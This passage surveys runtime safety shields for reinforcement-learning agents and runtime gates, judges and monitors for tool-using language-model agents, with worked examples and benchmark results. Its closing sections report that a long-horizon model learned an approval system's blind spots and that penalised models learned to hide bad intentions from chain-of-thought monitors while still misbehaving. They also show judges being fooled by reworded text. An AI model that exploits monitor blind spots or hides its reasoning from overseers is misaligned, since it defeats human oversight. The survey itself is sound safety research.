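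A designer who has the agent's complete policy can avoid the problem by using a model checker to calculate the total risk before deployment. But a shield has to work with any policy, including one that changes as the agent learns.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

Heck and colleagues describe two shields that each keep one of the guarantees and weaken the other. The optimistic shield assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible on every path it didn't take. At each decision, it adds

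(probability of the path so far) × (risk of the chosen action − lowest available risk)

to a running total. It allows the action if the total is no more than the limit minus the lowest risk the agent could have had at the start.

Suppose the robot has three trips to make and a total limit of 0.05. On each trip it can cross the aisle or take the detour, so the lowest possible risk is 0. If it always wants to cross, the calculation goes as follows:

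| Trip | Amount added for crossing | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 0.02 = 0.0200 | 0.0200 | Allowed |
| 2 | 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 | 0.0396 | Allowed |
| 3 | 0.9604 × 0.02 = 0.0192 | 0.0588 | Blocked |

The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour on all other paths and in all later decisions. Three crossings would have a risk of 0.0588, so the shield blocks the first one. Once the robot has taken the detour, the worst it can do is cross twice, with a risk of 0.0396, so the shield allows both remaining crossings.

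In this example, both shields keep the robot within its limit, because its path doesn't branch until there is a collision. Now suppose that before each trip, a dispatcher picks one of ten similar aisles at random. The path to the first crossing then has a probability of 0.1, so the optimistic shield adds only 0.002 for it. Later paths are even less likely, and the total never reaches 0.003. The shield therefore allows every crossing, and after 100 trips the probability of a collision is 87%. This happens because the shield counts only the risk in the aisles the robot visited, as if the robot would have taken the detour in all the others.

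The pessimistic shield never breaks the limit, but it can be extremely restrictive. With 100 trips ahead and only one aisle, it makes the robot take 98 detours before the first crossing.

Heck and colleagues compare the optimistic shield to a presumption of innocence and the pessimistic shield to a presumption of guilt. The optimistic shield never interferes with a policy that respects the limit, but it guarantees only that the agent's actions so far could be part of such a policy. The pessimistic shield keeps every agent within the limit and interferes only while the agent's actions could still be part of a policy that breaks it. When the limit is 0, both shields behave the same as the classical one.

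### Saturated shields and how to build one

In the example with two rooms, the pessimistic shield blocks the harmful action in both, although allowing it in one would respect the limit. A shield could also allow the harmful action with a probability of up to p in the left room and up to 1 − p in the right. The total risk would then be at most

0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

Heck and colleagues call a shield saturated if it keeps every agent within the limit and allowing any further policy would break that limit. They prove that a saturated shield always exists, but the proof doesn't provide a general way to compute one. Usually many saturated shields exist, and they differ in where they let the agent take risks. In the two rooms, each value of p gives a different shield.

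They therefore build a shield step by step from recorded behaviour:

1. The program starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. It takes one choice from the record, together with everything that happened before it.
3. It calculates the highest risk that any agent could have if the shield also allowed this choice.
4. If this risk is within the limit, the program adds the choice to the shield. Otherwise, it leaves the shield as it was.
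5. It moves on to the next recorded choice.

If the record contains the harmful action in both rooms, the program accepts whichever comes first and rejects the other. A useless risk early in the record can therefore use up the allowance that a useful one needs later. As the program processes more data, the shield approaches a saturated one.

In an online version, the agent collects the data as it runs, and the program updates the shield after each run. The shield therefore blocks a new risky choice the first time but may allow it in later runs.

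Updating the shield after every step, instead of at the end of the run, would be unsafe. Suppose each run in the two-room example starts with the strictest shield. If the agent enters the left room and proposes the harmful action, the program calculates that allowing it there gives a total risk of 0.5, and accepts it. If the agent enters the right room instead, the program accepts the harmful action there for the same reason. Each updated shield is safe, but an agent that always chooses the harmful action would cause a violation in every run.

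### How the shields compared

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on the slippery grid, two problems in which a drone makes deliveries, and a problem in which a device has to serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. Each run lasted 50 steps. They built the offline shield from a million recorded steps and also tested an additive threshold shield, which limits how much an action may raise the risk. The table gives their results for an agent trained only for reward, with a limit of 0.2:

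| Problem | Risk without a shield | Choices allowed by the classical shield | Threshold shield: risk | Threshold shield: choices allowed | Constructed shield: risk | Constructed shield: choices allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery grid | 0.125 | 2.0% | 0.125 | 73.5% | 0.125 | 96.8% |
| Battery | 0.479 | 77.1% | 0.479 | about 100% | 0.097 | 90.8% |
| Small drone problem | 0.240 | 20.7% | 0.240 | about 100% | 0.200 | 65.6% |
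| Large drone problem | 0.912 | 16.0% | 0.139 | 91.5% | 0.200 | 74.3% |

The threshold shield broke the limit in the battery problem and the small drone problem, where it hardly intervened. In the large drone problem it did better than the constructed shield on both measures, but a designer couldn't have relied on this. When the limit was 0.05 and the agent chose its actions at random, the threshold shield let the risk in that problem rise to 0.101.

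The constructed shield needs examples of what the agent will do. In the small drone problem, it allowed a randomly acting agent 72.2% of choices, the same as the classical shield. Such an agent rarely repeats a long sequence of actions, so permission tied to one sequence seldom applies again. A version that ignored the past and gave permission by state allowed 81.2% and stayed well within the limit, with a risk of 0.027. But for agents trained for reward, this version was often much stricter, and in the large drone problem it allowed no more than the classical shield.

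The optimistic shield was disappointing. It allowed the random agent nearly every choice in the large drone problem, and the risk reached 0.78 despite a limit of 0.01. The pessimistic shield was practically as strict as the classical one in every test.

Using the constructed shields took about 0.4 to 1.5 ms per decision, including the simulator's running time. That would fit easily into the warehouse robot's 100 ms cycle, though these are averages, not upper bounds. The online version slows down as runs get longer, and it took just under 4 ms in the slowest test, which had runs of 200 steps. The constructed shields used up to 432 MB of additional memory, while the classical shield used at most about 11 MB. In most tests, 40,000 recorded steps were enough for the offline shield to allow nearly as many choices as it ever would.

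All the guarantees assume that the model's probabilities are correct. If stalls are twice as common as the model assumes, a shield that calculates a risk of 0.05 may be allowing a risk of 0.1.

### Checking the next decision while the agent moves

Calculating the risk of every action in every state before the agent starts can take too long. Jansen and colleagues needed about six hours to prepare a threshold shield that looked ten steps ahead in a game with several moving opponents. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) proposed calculating only the risks the agent is about to face. One of their examples is a service robot in a factory where transporters move parts along narrow corridors. The robot has to choose a direction only at junctions, so a computer can analyse the next junction while the robot drives towards it.

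In the 2022 version, Könighofer and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. When the agent leaves a junction, the program works out every situation it might meet at the next one, including all possible positions of the other agents.
2. It builds a small MDP that covers these situations and a fixed number of steps after them.
3. A model checker calculates the lowest possible probability of a violation for each direction the agent could take.
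4. When the agent arrives, the shield blocks the directions that are too risky.

If another agent chooses a direction in the meantime, the program can discard the possibilities this rules out and update the risks. It can reuse much of the earlier calculation, and a direction with no risk never needs an update.

They tested the method on a two-player version of *Snake*. Each snake tries to eat all the apples of its own colour before the other finishes, or to cut the other snake off. The shield tries to prevent the agent's snake from running into itself or its opponent. They measured 200 shield computations:

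| Steps ahead | Average time | Longest time measured |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 17 | Under 1 second | Under 1 second |
| 20 | Under 1 second | About 3 seconds |
| Close to 30 | More than 10 seconds | Minutes |

The computation time grows exponentially with the number of steps, but making the snakes longer had little effect on it. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no worst-case time limit, so a computation could take longer than the longest one measured. The agent may therefore reach a junction before the program has decided what to block. They recommend the method only where the agent can wait or do something else in the meantime.

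The warehouse robot can wait at the edge of the aisle, so it could use this method to decide which aisle to enter next. It couldn't use the method to choose an action every 100 ms, or while standing in the middle of an aisle.

As in model predictive control, the agent can also run into a trap just beyond the fixed number of steps. Könighofer and colleagues recommend looking further ahead than the longest distance between neighbouring junctions. This makes such traps less likely but doesn't rule them out.

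### Agents that learn behind a shield

With the shield looking 15 steps ahead, a simple learning agent never lost through a collision during training. In 100 games after training, the agent with its shield still in place won 96, while an agent trained without a shield won 54.

Könighofer and colleagues then asked whether an agent that trains behind a shield learns to be safe without it. They used a neural network and rewarded it for winning, including by cutting off its opponent, which is risky. They also tried an "informed" shield, which gives the agent a penalty of 100 points for every action it blocks. Each trained agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one that had a limit of 0.01:

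| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield with a limit of 0.01 | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield with a limit of 0.01 | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield with a limit of 0.5 | 741 | 925 |

With the shield, all four agents did about equally well. Without it, the agents that had trained with one won far fewer games. The shield had blocked their dangerous actions, so they never received the bad rewards that would have taught them to avoid those actions.

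The penalties helped, but not enough. Könighofer and colleagues suspect that the penalties come too early. The shield blocks actions that could lead to a collision several steps later, and a penalty at that point may be harder to learn from than the collision itself. They advise keeping the shield on after training. An agent trained without a shield also won 43 more games when one was added afterward.

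A very strict shield can lower the agent's rewards. In an earlier test with a more cautious agent, rewards during training were slightly lower with a limit of 0.01 than with 0.5. The strict shield kept the agent away from apples near the other snake, which gave that snake time to finish first.

### When the agent cannot observe the state

The shields described so far are given the agent's current state. A robot that relies on a microphone or a camera may be wrong about its state. Carr and colleagues proposed a shield that keeps a list of all the states the agent could be in and allows only actions that are safe in every one of them. This shield doesn't need the probabilities of sensor errors. But if the microphone can miss a vehicle, "a vehicle is approaching" stays on the list however often the robot listens, so the shield never lets the robot cross if crossing is unsafe when a vehicle is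 approaching.

Scarbro and colleagues make the list shorter with conformal prediction. They tested the method on a simulated aircraft that steers along a taxiway using a camera. The vision program returns a set of positions that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield allows an action only if it is safe in every position in the set. For example, if the aircraft could be near either edge, the shield would block both turns and allow it only to go straight. With this shield, the aircraft was less likely to reach an unsafe state than with one that treated a single position estimate from the camera as correct.

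Like a conformal monitor, the shield can undermine its own calibration, because it changes how the aircraft steers and therefore which images the camera records. The guarantee also covers only one action at a time and assumes that the aircraft's position estimates will be perfect after that action.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) avoids the first problem by estimating how often each error occurs in each state. A change in steering affects how often the aircraft is near the edge, but not how often the camera is wrong when the aircraft is there. Because the estimates come from limited data, the paper uses a range for each error rate. The shield then tracks all beliefs consistent with these ranges and the observations so far, using a cautious form of the filtering described in "Monitoring execution and estimating risk". It allows an action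 only if, under all those beliefs, the action is acceptable with probability at least β.

Suppose the robot's microphone stays silent, and a vehicle was approaching with probability 0.2 beforehand:

| | Best estimate | Least favourable values in the range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of detecting a vehicle | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Probability of a false alarm | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Probability of a vehicle after silence | 0.027 | 0.056 |
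| Probability that crossing is acceptable | 0.973 | 0.944 |

With β = 0.95, a shield that used only the best estimates would allow the crossing, but this one blocks it.

An acceptable action can still have some risk of its own. If every acceptable action keeps the agent in a safe set of states with probability at least 0.99, the guarantee for one step is only 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.94.

Scarbro and Mangal compared shields on four simulated problems, including the taxiing aircraft. Their method was most useful where a shield based on single estimates was too optimistic and one based on a list of possible states blocked too much. But it has to solve optimisation problems at every step to track the possible beliefs, and it was too slow for the largest models. A version that samples beliefs instead of covering them all can handle larger models but doesn't have the same guarantee.

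Their method also assumes that the designer knows exactly how actions affect the state. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* covers agents that can observe the state but have to learn the effects of their actions from data. Like the interval monitor, it gives each probability a range and uses the worst values. If the robot stalls in 5% to 20% of crossings, the collision risk of a crossing could be as high as 0.04, so a shield with a limit of 0.03 per action would block the crossing until more data narrowed the range.

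## Runtime checks on language-model agents that use tools

A shield needs a model of what each action does and how often it goes wrong, and nobody has such a model for an assistant that pays invoices. Suppose the office of the robot's warehouse uses a language model to answer e-mail, pay suppliers and edit files. The language model writes tool calls, which are short structured commands such as "transfer 300 euros to this account", and another program carries them out. Whether a payment does harm may depend on the invoice being genuine, which no table of transition probabilities covers.

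### When the action is an e-mail or a payment

Many of the assistant's actions are irreversible. It can't recall an e-mail that someone has already read, so a check has to come before the call. But the assistant has an easier default action than the robot, because it can avoid sending a forbidden e-mail by doing nothing. The tools also usually wait for the assistant's call, so a check that takes a second does little harm, whereas the games in "Choosing how long to deliberate" would have continued during the check. Waiting can still do harm if an invoice becomes overdue.

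Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a preprint by a single author, describes an assistant of this kind with three rules:

- It must never e-mail personal data to anyone who isn't on an approved list.
- It must never transfer more than a fixed amount to the same recipient in one day.
- Once the user withdraws its access, it must send nothing more.

A program can check the second rule by adding up payments and the third by storing one fact. The first rule depends on whether a text contains personal data. A program can only estimate this, usually by using another language model as a judge, and that model makes mistakes.

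Tools often don't enforce the rules an agent is supposed to follow. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied a simulated airline whose cancellation tool checks that a booking exists but not that the airline's policy allows the cancellation. If the agent makes a forbidden cancellation, the tool reports success. With GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, 78% of failures left the database in a wrong state without any error message.

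Newer models also act too early. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) counts an action as supported only if the agent first established every requirement for it. The best of ten combinations of a model and its surrounding software handled 67.2% of test cases correctly, although a case can also fail for other reasons, such as a call with the wrong target.

### Rules with a trigger

Wang, Poskitt and Sun designed *AgentSpec* (2025), a language in which a user can write rules for an agent. Each rule has three parts. For the assistant, one might be:

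| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The assistant is about to transfer money |
| Condition | The amount is more than 1,000 euros |
| Enforcement | The user has to confirm the transfer first |

A rule can make the agent re-examine what it has done instead of involving the user. Wang and colleagues applied the language to agents that run code, agents that control a body in a simulated or real space, and self-driving cars. Comparing an amount with a limit takes almost no time, but waiting for a person to confirm may take hours.

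### Checking a call while the model writes it

Some requirements concern the sequence of tool calls. For example, an online shop's agent must identify a customer before it opens an order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces such requirements. In its rule language, the shop can allow the agent to display an order only if the agent has already looked up the customer, the lookup succeeded and the order belongs to that customer. Agent-C checks the last condition in the shop's database, because the conversation may not show whose order it is.

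Each call goes through these steps:

1. The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments.
2. Agent-C reads the relevant entries in the database.
3. It translates the rules, the earlier calls and the new call into logical formulas. A solver, which is a program that determines whether formulas can all be true together, looks for some way to continue the session that satisfies the rules.
4. If the solver finds one, the call goes ahead. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and the model writes another.
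5. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the agent receives an error message.

If Agent-C has access to the model's token probabilities, it can delete the rejected call and let the model continue from that point. With a commercial model available only through its provider, it has to send the whole prompt again. When both approaches were tested with the same small model on the shop's tasks, the first averaged 359 output tokens per call to the model and the second averaged 600.

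Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C allows complies with the rules, provided the earlier calls did. If the solver doesn't find a valid continuation within two minutes, the call doesn't go ahead, so a slow check delays the agent without making it less safe. The proof assumes that no other program changes the database in the meantime.

They tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and compared it with AgentSpec and with DynaGuard, a language model that judges each action against a written policy. These are the results for an agent based on Qwen3-32B. The first two columns of figures cover the shop's 115 ordinary tasks, and the times are averages that also include the tasks for an airline:

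| Check | Followed the policy | Followed the policy and completed the task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 333 s |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 409 s |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 494 s |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 480 s |

The perfect score follows from the proof if the rules match the policy. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, and AgentSpec's designers might have written better ones. AgentSpec completed 38.7% of the airline tasks, and Agent-C completed 35.8%. Agent-C added 147 seconds per task, but some of that may be due to longer conversations, since an agent that skips a required step can finish sooner.

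Without any checks, stronger models followed the shop's policy more often than weaker ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed it in 93% of ordinary tasks and GPT-5 in 92% (both models are from 2025). But in 17 scenarios where a simulated customer wanted something forbidden, Claude Sonnet 4.5 provided it 29% of the time without Agent-C and never with it. Agent-C also raised the model's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 76.5% to 80.5%.

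Someone still has to translate the policy into rules. In one test, rules that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote from the policy document worked as well as the hand-written ones. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic. Their review of 38 studies, *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The benchmark used a different language and task, but a solver can't detect when a rule fails to express what its author intended.

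### What a gate can enforce

Ray proves which rules a "gate" can enforce, where a gate is a program that decides on each call before it takes effect. As with the classical shield, a gate enforces a rule if it stops every violation and leaves a compliant agent's actions unchanged.

According to the theorem, a gate can enforce a rule without interfering with compliant agents exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate can recognise which histories are still acceptable. If both conditions hold, the gate tracks the history and blocks any call that would make it unacceptable. A blocked call has no effect, so the history stays acceptable. A compliant agent never proposes such a call, so the gate never interferes with it.

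Ray's example of a rule that no gate can enforce is "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". When the assistant proposes a payment, the gate has to decide immediately whether to allow it. If the gate blocks the payment, it may be interfering with an assistant that would have sent the confirmation next. If the gate allows the payment, the assistant may never send the confirmation, and the gate can't reverse the payment. A program that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce the rule.

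A designer can often avoid the problem by changing the order of events. "The assistant never pays without the user's prior approval" is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it by keeping a record of which payments the user has approved.

Agent-C's language can express the rule about confirmations, but Agent-C can't guarantee that the agent obeys it. Agent-C allows the payment because a confirmation could still follow. If the model then ends the session without one, Agent-C marks the session as having ended in error, but the payment has already gone through. The proof that a whole session complies covers only sessions without this mark.

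The theorem's other condition concerns what the gate can keep track of. To enforce the daily limit, the gate needs one counter per recipient per day. If the limit is 500 euros and the assistant has already paid a supplier 300 and then 150 that day, the gate allows a further 50 but blocks 100. Ray shows that the time per decision grows only slowly with the number of recipients.

For rules built from such counters, which only go up, a program can also determine in advance whether a set of rules could ever block anything, which helps find rules with no effect. This problem is in PSPACE, so solving it may still take a long time in the worst case. If the rules can use two counters that can also go down and be tested for zero, no program can answer the question for every set of rules, but the gate could still enforce the rules during execution.

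### When the gate needs a judge

The theorem assumes that the gate always receives correct answers to questions such as "does this e-mail contain personal data?" A real judge produces a score, and the designer chooses the threshold at which the gate blocks a call. With a lower threshold, the gate misses fewer violations but blocks more harmless calls.

Ray applies a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, to this choice. For any rate of missed violations, the information available to the judge determines the lowest possible rate of false blocks. Combining several judges that use the same information can't bring the rate below that limit. A judge with more information, such as one that can also look up who owns an account, might do better.

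To choose a threshold with a guarantee, Ray uses a form of the conformal prediction described in "Monitoring execution and estimating risk". The test used 23 judges and 132 short instructions, 97 legitimate and 35 harmful. Half the examples were used to set the threshold and the other half to test it.

When Ray required the gate to miss at most 5% of violations, every judge's threshold blocked everything. This is weak evidence about the judges, because the method needs at least 19 recorded violations for a 5% limit, and only half of the 35 violations, 17 or 18, were used to set the threshold. With a 10% limit, the gate based on Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, missed 1% of harmful instructions but blocked 78% of legitimate ones. The small sample was partly responsible for this too, because it meant the threshold couldn't miss any of the violations used to set it.

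Long tasks require a stricter threshold. If the assistant makes 20 calls and the probability of letting any violation through must stay below 5%, Ray's simplest method allows a miss rate of 0.25% per call. The designer then needs at least 399 recorded violations. Ray also describes a version that treats each run as one example, which avoids dividing the 5% limit by 20.

The guarantee assumes that future violations resemble the recorded ones. Ray tested this assumption by changing the text shown to the judge but not the action. With the threshold fixed, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges tested. A threshold calibrated on ordinary mistakes therefore doesn't protect against someone trying to deceive the judge.

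### Blocking changes what happens next

Testing a gate on records of earlier runs in which no gate was active can be misleading. Ray shows that no method using only such records and the judge's scores can determine how much intervention a safe gate will need. Suppose two assistants have produced identical records, and a gate would have blocked the first call in each. After the block, one assistant stops and the other proposes a new violation. The second assistant needs more intervention, but the records don't distinguish it from the first.

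Ray calculated the best possible gates exactly for a small two-step example. Under the same limit on risk, a gate that used the full history so far had an average cost of 0.551, compared with 1.137 for the best gate with a fixed threshold.

Ray also ran a small language-model agent through 949 simulated tasks in which an attacker tried to make it do something harmful:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | User's task completed |
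|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |

The first judge stopped most attacks by blocking most calls. The second interfered far less, but the difference between 30 and 45 attacks could be due to chance.

In a separate comparison, Ray ran 389 tasks both with and without each gate. With the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when it was off and 5 only when it was on. For the other gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with the gate on as proof that blocking changes the agent's later behaviour, although some could reflect ordinary variation between runs. Measuring a gate's whole effect requires running it during the test rather than replaying old records.

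### Predicting a violation several steps ahead

The gates above check the current call, while *ProbGuard* (2025) estimates how likely the agent is to break a rule later on. Before deployment, it collects records of the agent's runs and reduces each situation to a few true-or-false facts. It then counts how often one situation follows another. The result is a Markov chain, which is like an MDP without a choice of actions, because the probabilities already reflect the agent's usual choices.

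Suppose that after the assistant opens a file with personal data, it next begins an e-mail to an outside address in 20% of runs, and that 10% of those e-mails end up including personal data. If this is the only way to break the rule, the risk of breaking it is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 when the assistant opens the file and 0.1 when it begins the e-mail. With a threshold of 0.05, the monitor would intervene when the assistant begins the e-mail, before the e-mail contains any personal data.

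The program also calculates how far the learned probabilities might be from the true ones. For a single probability, a standard bound requires 738 observations to be 95% sure that the estimate is within 0.05 of the truth, and about 18,400 to be within 0.01. The records may not contain that many observations of rare situations.

ProbGuard added less than 50 ms of computation for embodied agents and about 100 ms for self-driving cars. A 100 ms delay would be fine for an e-mail assistant, but it would take up the warehouse robot's entire decision cycle.

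Reducing a situation to a few facts can hide important differences. "The assistant is writing to an outside address" may describe both a routine order and a serious leak. The probabilities also describe the agent as it was when the program collected the records, so they may no longer hold after the model is updated or once the monitor starts to intervene. Ray notes that prediction can give the agent more time to change course but doesn't extend the class of rules a gate can enforce.

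### Looking facts up before committing to a plan

An agent can also make a mistake because it has guessed something that it could have checked. Qu (2026), in *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning*, keeps the agent's observations and its guesses in separate lists. The procedure works as follows:

1. A language model proposes several plans and lists what has to be true for each one to work.
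2. For each unknown fact, a prediction model estimates the probability that it is true and how reliable that estimate is.
3. If the estimate is close to 50% or unreliable, the agent looks the fact up. Otherwise it uses the prediction to discard plans that don't fit.
4. When no unknown facts remain, or the agent has used up its allowance of lookups, the program picks the best remaining plan. A verifier accepts it only if the observed facts support everything it needs.
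5. During execution, the agent re-plans if an action fails or if an observation contradicts something that the rest of the plan depends on.

The verifier ignores the predictions, so errors in them don't affect Qu's guarantee. The probability that an accepted plan is feasible is at least

1 − Σ ε(p),

where the sum runs over the facts the agent has established since the start and ε(p) is the probability that fact p is wrong. Suppose the assistant checks that an order exists, that the goods have arrived and that the bank account belongs to the supplier. If each lookup is wrong at most 1% of the time, the plan is feasible with probability at least 97%.

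A wrong prediction can still make the agent discard a good plan. In the algorithm as Qu describes it, the agent doesn't go back to look up a fact it has predicted, so if the chosen plan needs that fact and the observed facts don't imply it, the verifier rejects the plan and the program returns nothing. The guarantee covers only feasibility. The assistant could establish every fact correctly and still make a payment that nobody had approved, or the supplier could change its bank account after the lookup.

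Qu tested the method in two simulated text worlds, one with household tasks and one with science experiments, neither of which involved e-mail or payments. On the 134 household tasks, the average success rate was 98.7%, compared with 98.3% for the best earlier system, a difference too small to mean much. Removing the verifier had a clearer effect, raising the failure rate from 2% to 9% and the number of planning rounds from 3 to 6.

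The program reached 98.7% success only after learning from its failures. Its success rate started at 88% and rose to about 98% after three or four rounds. Each lookup also uses some of the agent's limited steps, so checking everything could leave too few to finish the task.

### Safe actions and finished tasks

A check can prevent all harm by blocking every action, so *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), a study of agents that rely on stored information, also measures how many safe actions still go ahead. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) separates tasks that an agent completes within the rules from those it completes by breaking them. It also measures the recovery rate, which is how often the agent still completes its task after the verifier blocks something.

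Dantas and colleagues report that the verifier in that study blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. After a block, the agents often tried another unsafe action. Dantas and colleagues give this finding their lowest certainty rating because it comes from a single unreplicated study.

Reddy and colleagues found that blocking tool calls could help. They wrote four gates for the simulated airline, each a short program that reads the database and applies one rule, such as whether the fare and insurance allow a cancellation. If a gate rejects a call, the agent receives the reason and can try again. The gates take very little time because they don't use a language model. If a gate crashes, the call goes ahead, whereas a failed check in Agent-C blocks the call.

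In 250 runs with GPT-4o mini, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. In a repeat with 750 runs, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The probability of succeeding in all five attempts at the same task rose from 8% to 26%. Most of the improvement came from the 26 of 50 tasks in which a gate blocked something.

The two findings are compatible. In the airline tasks, a forbidden change to the database usually meant that the run had already failed, so blocking it gave the agent another chance. An invented example shows how much depends on what happens next. Suppose an agent without a gate makes a forbidden change in 40% of its runs, which then fail, and succeeds in half of the others:

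| Situation | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| No gate | 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% |
| A gate, but the agent never recovers from a block | 30% |
| A gate, and the agent recovers in 30% of blocked runs | 30% + 0.4 × 30% = 42% |
| The same, but false blocks also ruin half of the good runs | 15% + 12% = 27% |

A gate that makes no errors can prevent every violation without raising the agent's success rate. In one airline task, the same gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts.

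The airline gates varied greatly in accuracy. Reddy and colleagues compared each block with a correct solution to the task and found that all 161 blocks by the cancellation gate were right, but only 2 of 42 by the baggage gate were. They credit the cancellation gate with almost all of the improvement, but removing it from a set of five gates lowered success by only 2 points, and removing any of the others raised success. The evidence that the gates helped overall is therefore stronger than the evidence for why they helped.

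The gates made little difference when the tools already enforced the rules. In the simulated shop of τ²-bench, the later version of τ-bench that also contains the airline tasks, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% over 64 runs. The drop may be due to chance, though a mistake in one gate also blocked some valid calls. With the newer GPT-5.2, success on the airline tasks rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues haven't repeated that test. They wrote the gates for the same 50 tasks they tested them on, so the effect on new tasks could be smaller.

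### Monitoring whole runs

A sequence of calls may be unacceptable even if each call is acceptable on its own. For example, an assistant asked to free up disk space might delete old files one by one. It is allowed to delete each file, but together they were the only backups. A gate could prevent this with the rule "at least one backup must remain", but only if the designer thought to include it.

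OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed during limited use inside the company in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model further, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and gave users more control. It then restored limited access.

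OpenAI says that a model that works effectively over long periods can learn an approval system's blind spots. OpenAI therefore wants monitors to check what outcome a sequence of actions is leading to, as well as whether each action is allowed. A counter or a database lookup can rarely determine that outcome, so the check usually needs a judge. The trade-off between missed violations and false alarms therefore applies to whole sequences too.

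AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks* describes a different OpenAI system, in which the company's GPT-5.4 Thinking model reads the complete record of each agent session. The record includes the agent's tool calls and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. Within 30 minutes of the session's end, the system assigns a severity level and alerts security staff if something looks wrong. This review can reveal recurring problems, but it comes too late to stop a payment made during the session.

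Such a thorough review before every call would slow the agent down. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, warns that queries to a language model may take too long for a real-time monitor, and suggests using smaller models or preparing predictions in advance.

A monitor that reads an agent's chain of thought is reliable only if that text reflects why the agent acts as it does. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that penalising a model for bad intentions in its reasoning could teach it to hide them while still misbehaving. Ferrando recommends treating the language model as a closed box and checking its observable behaviour. A gate that compares a payment with a daily limit already works this way, so it blocks the same payments whatever the model writes in its reasoning.
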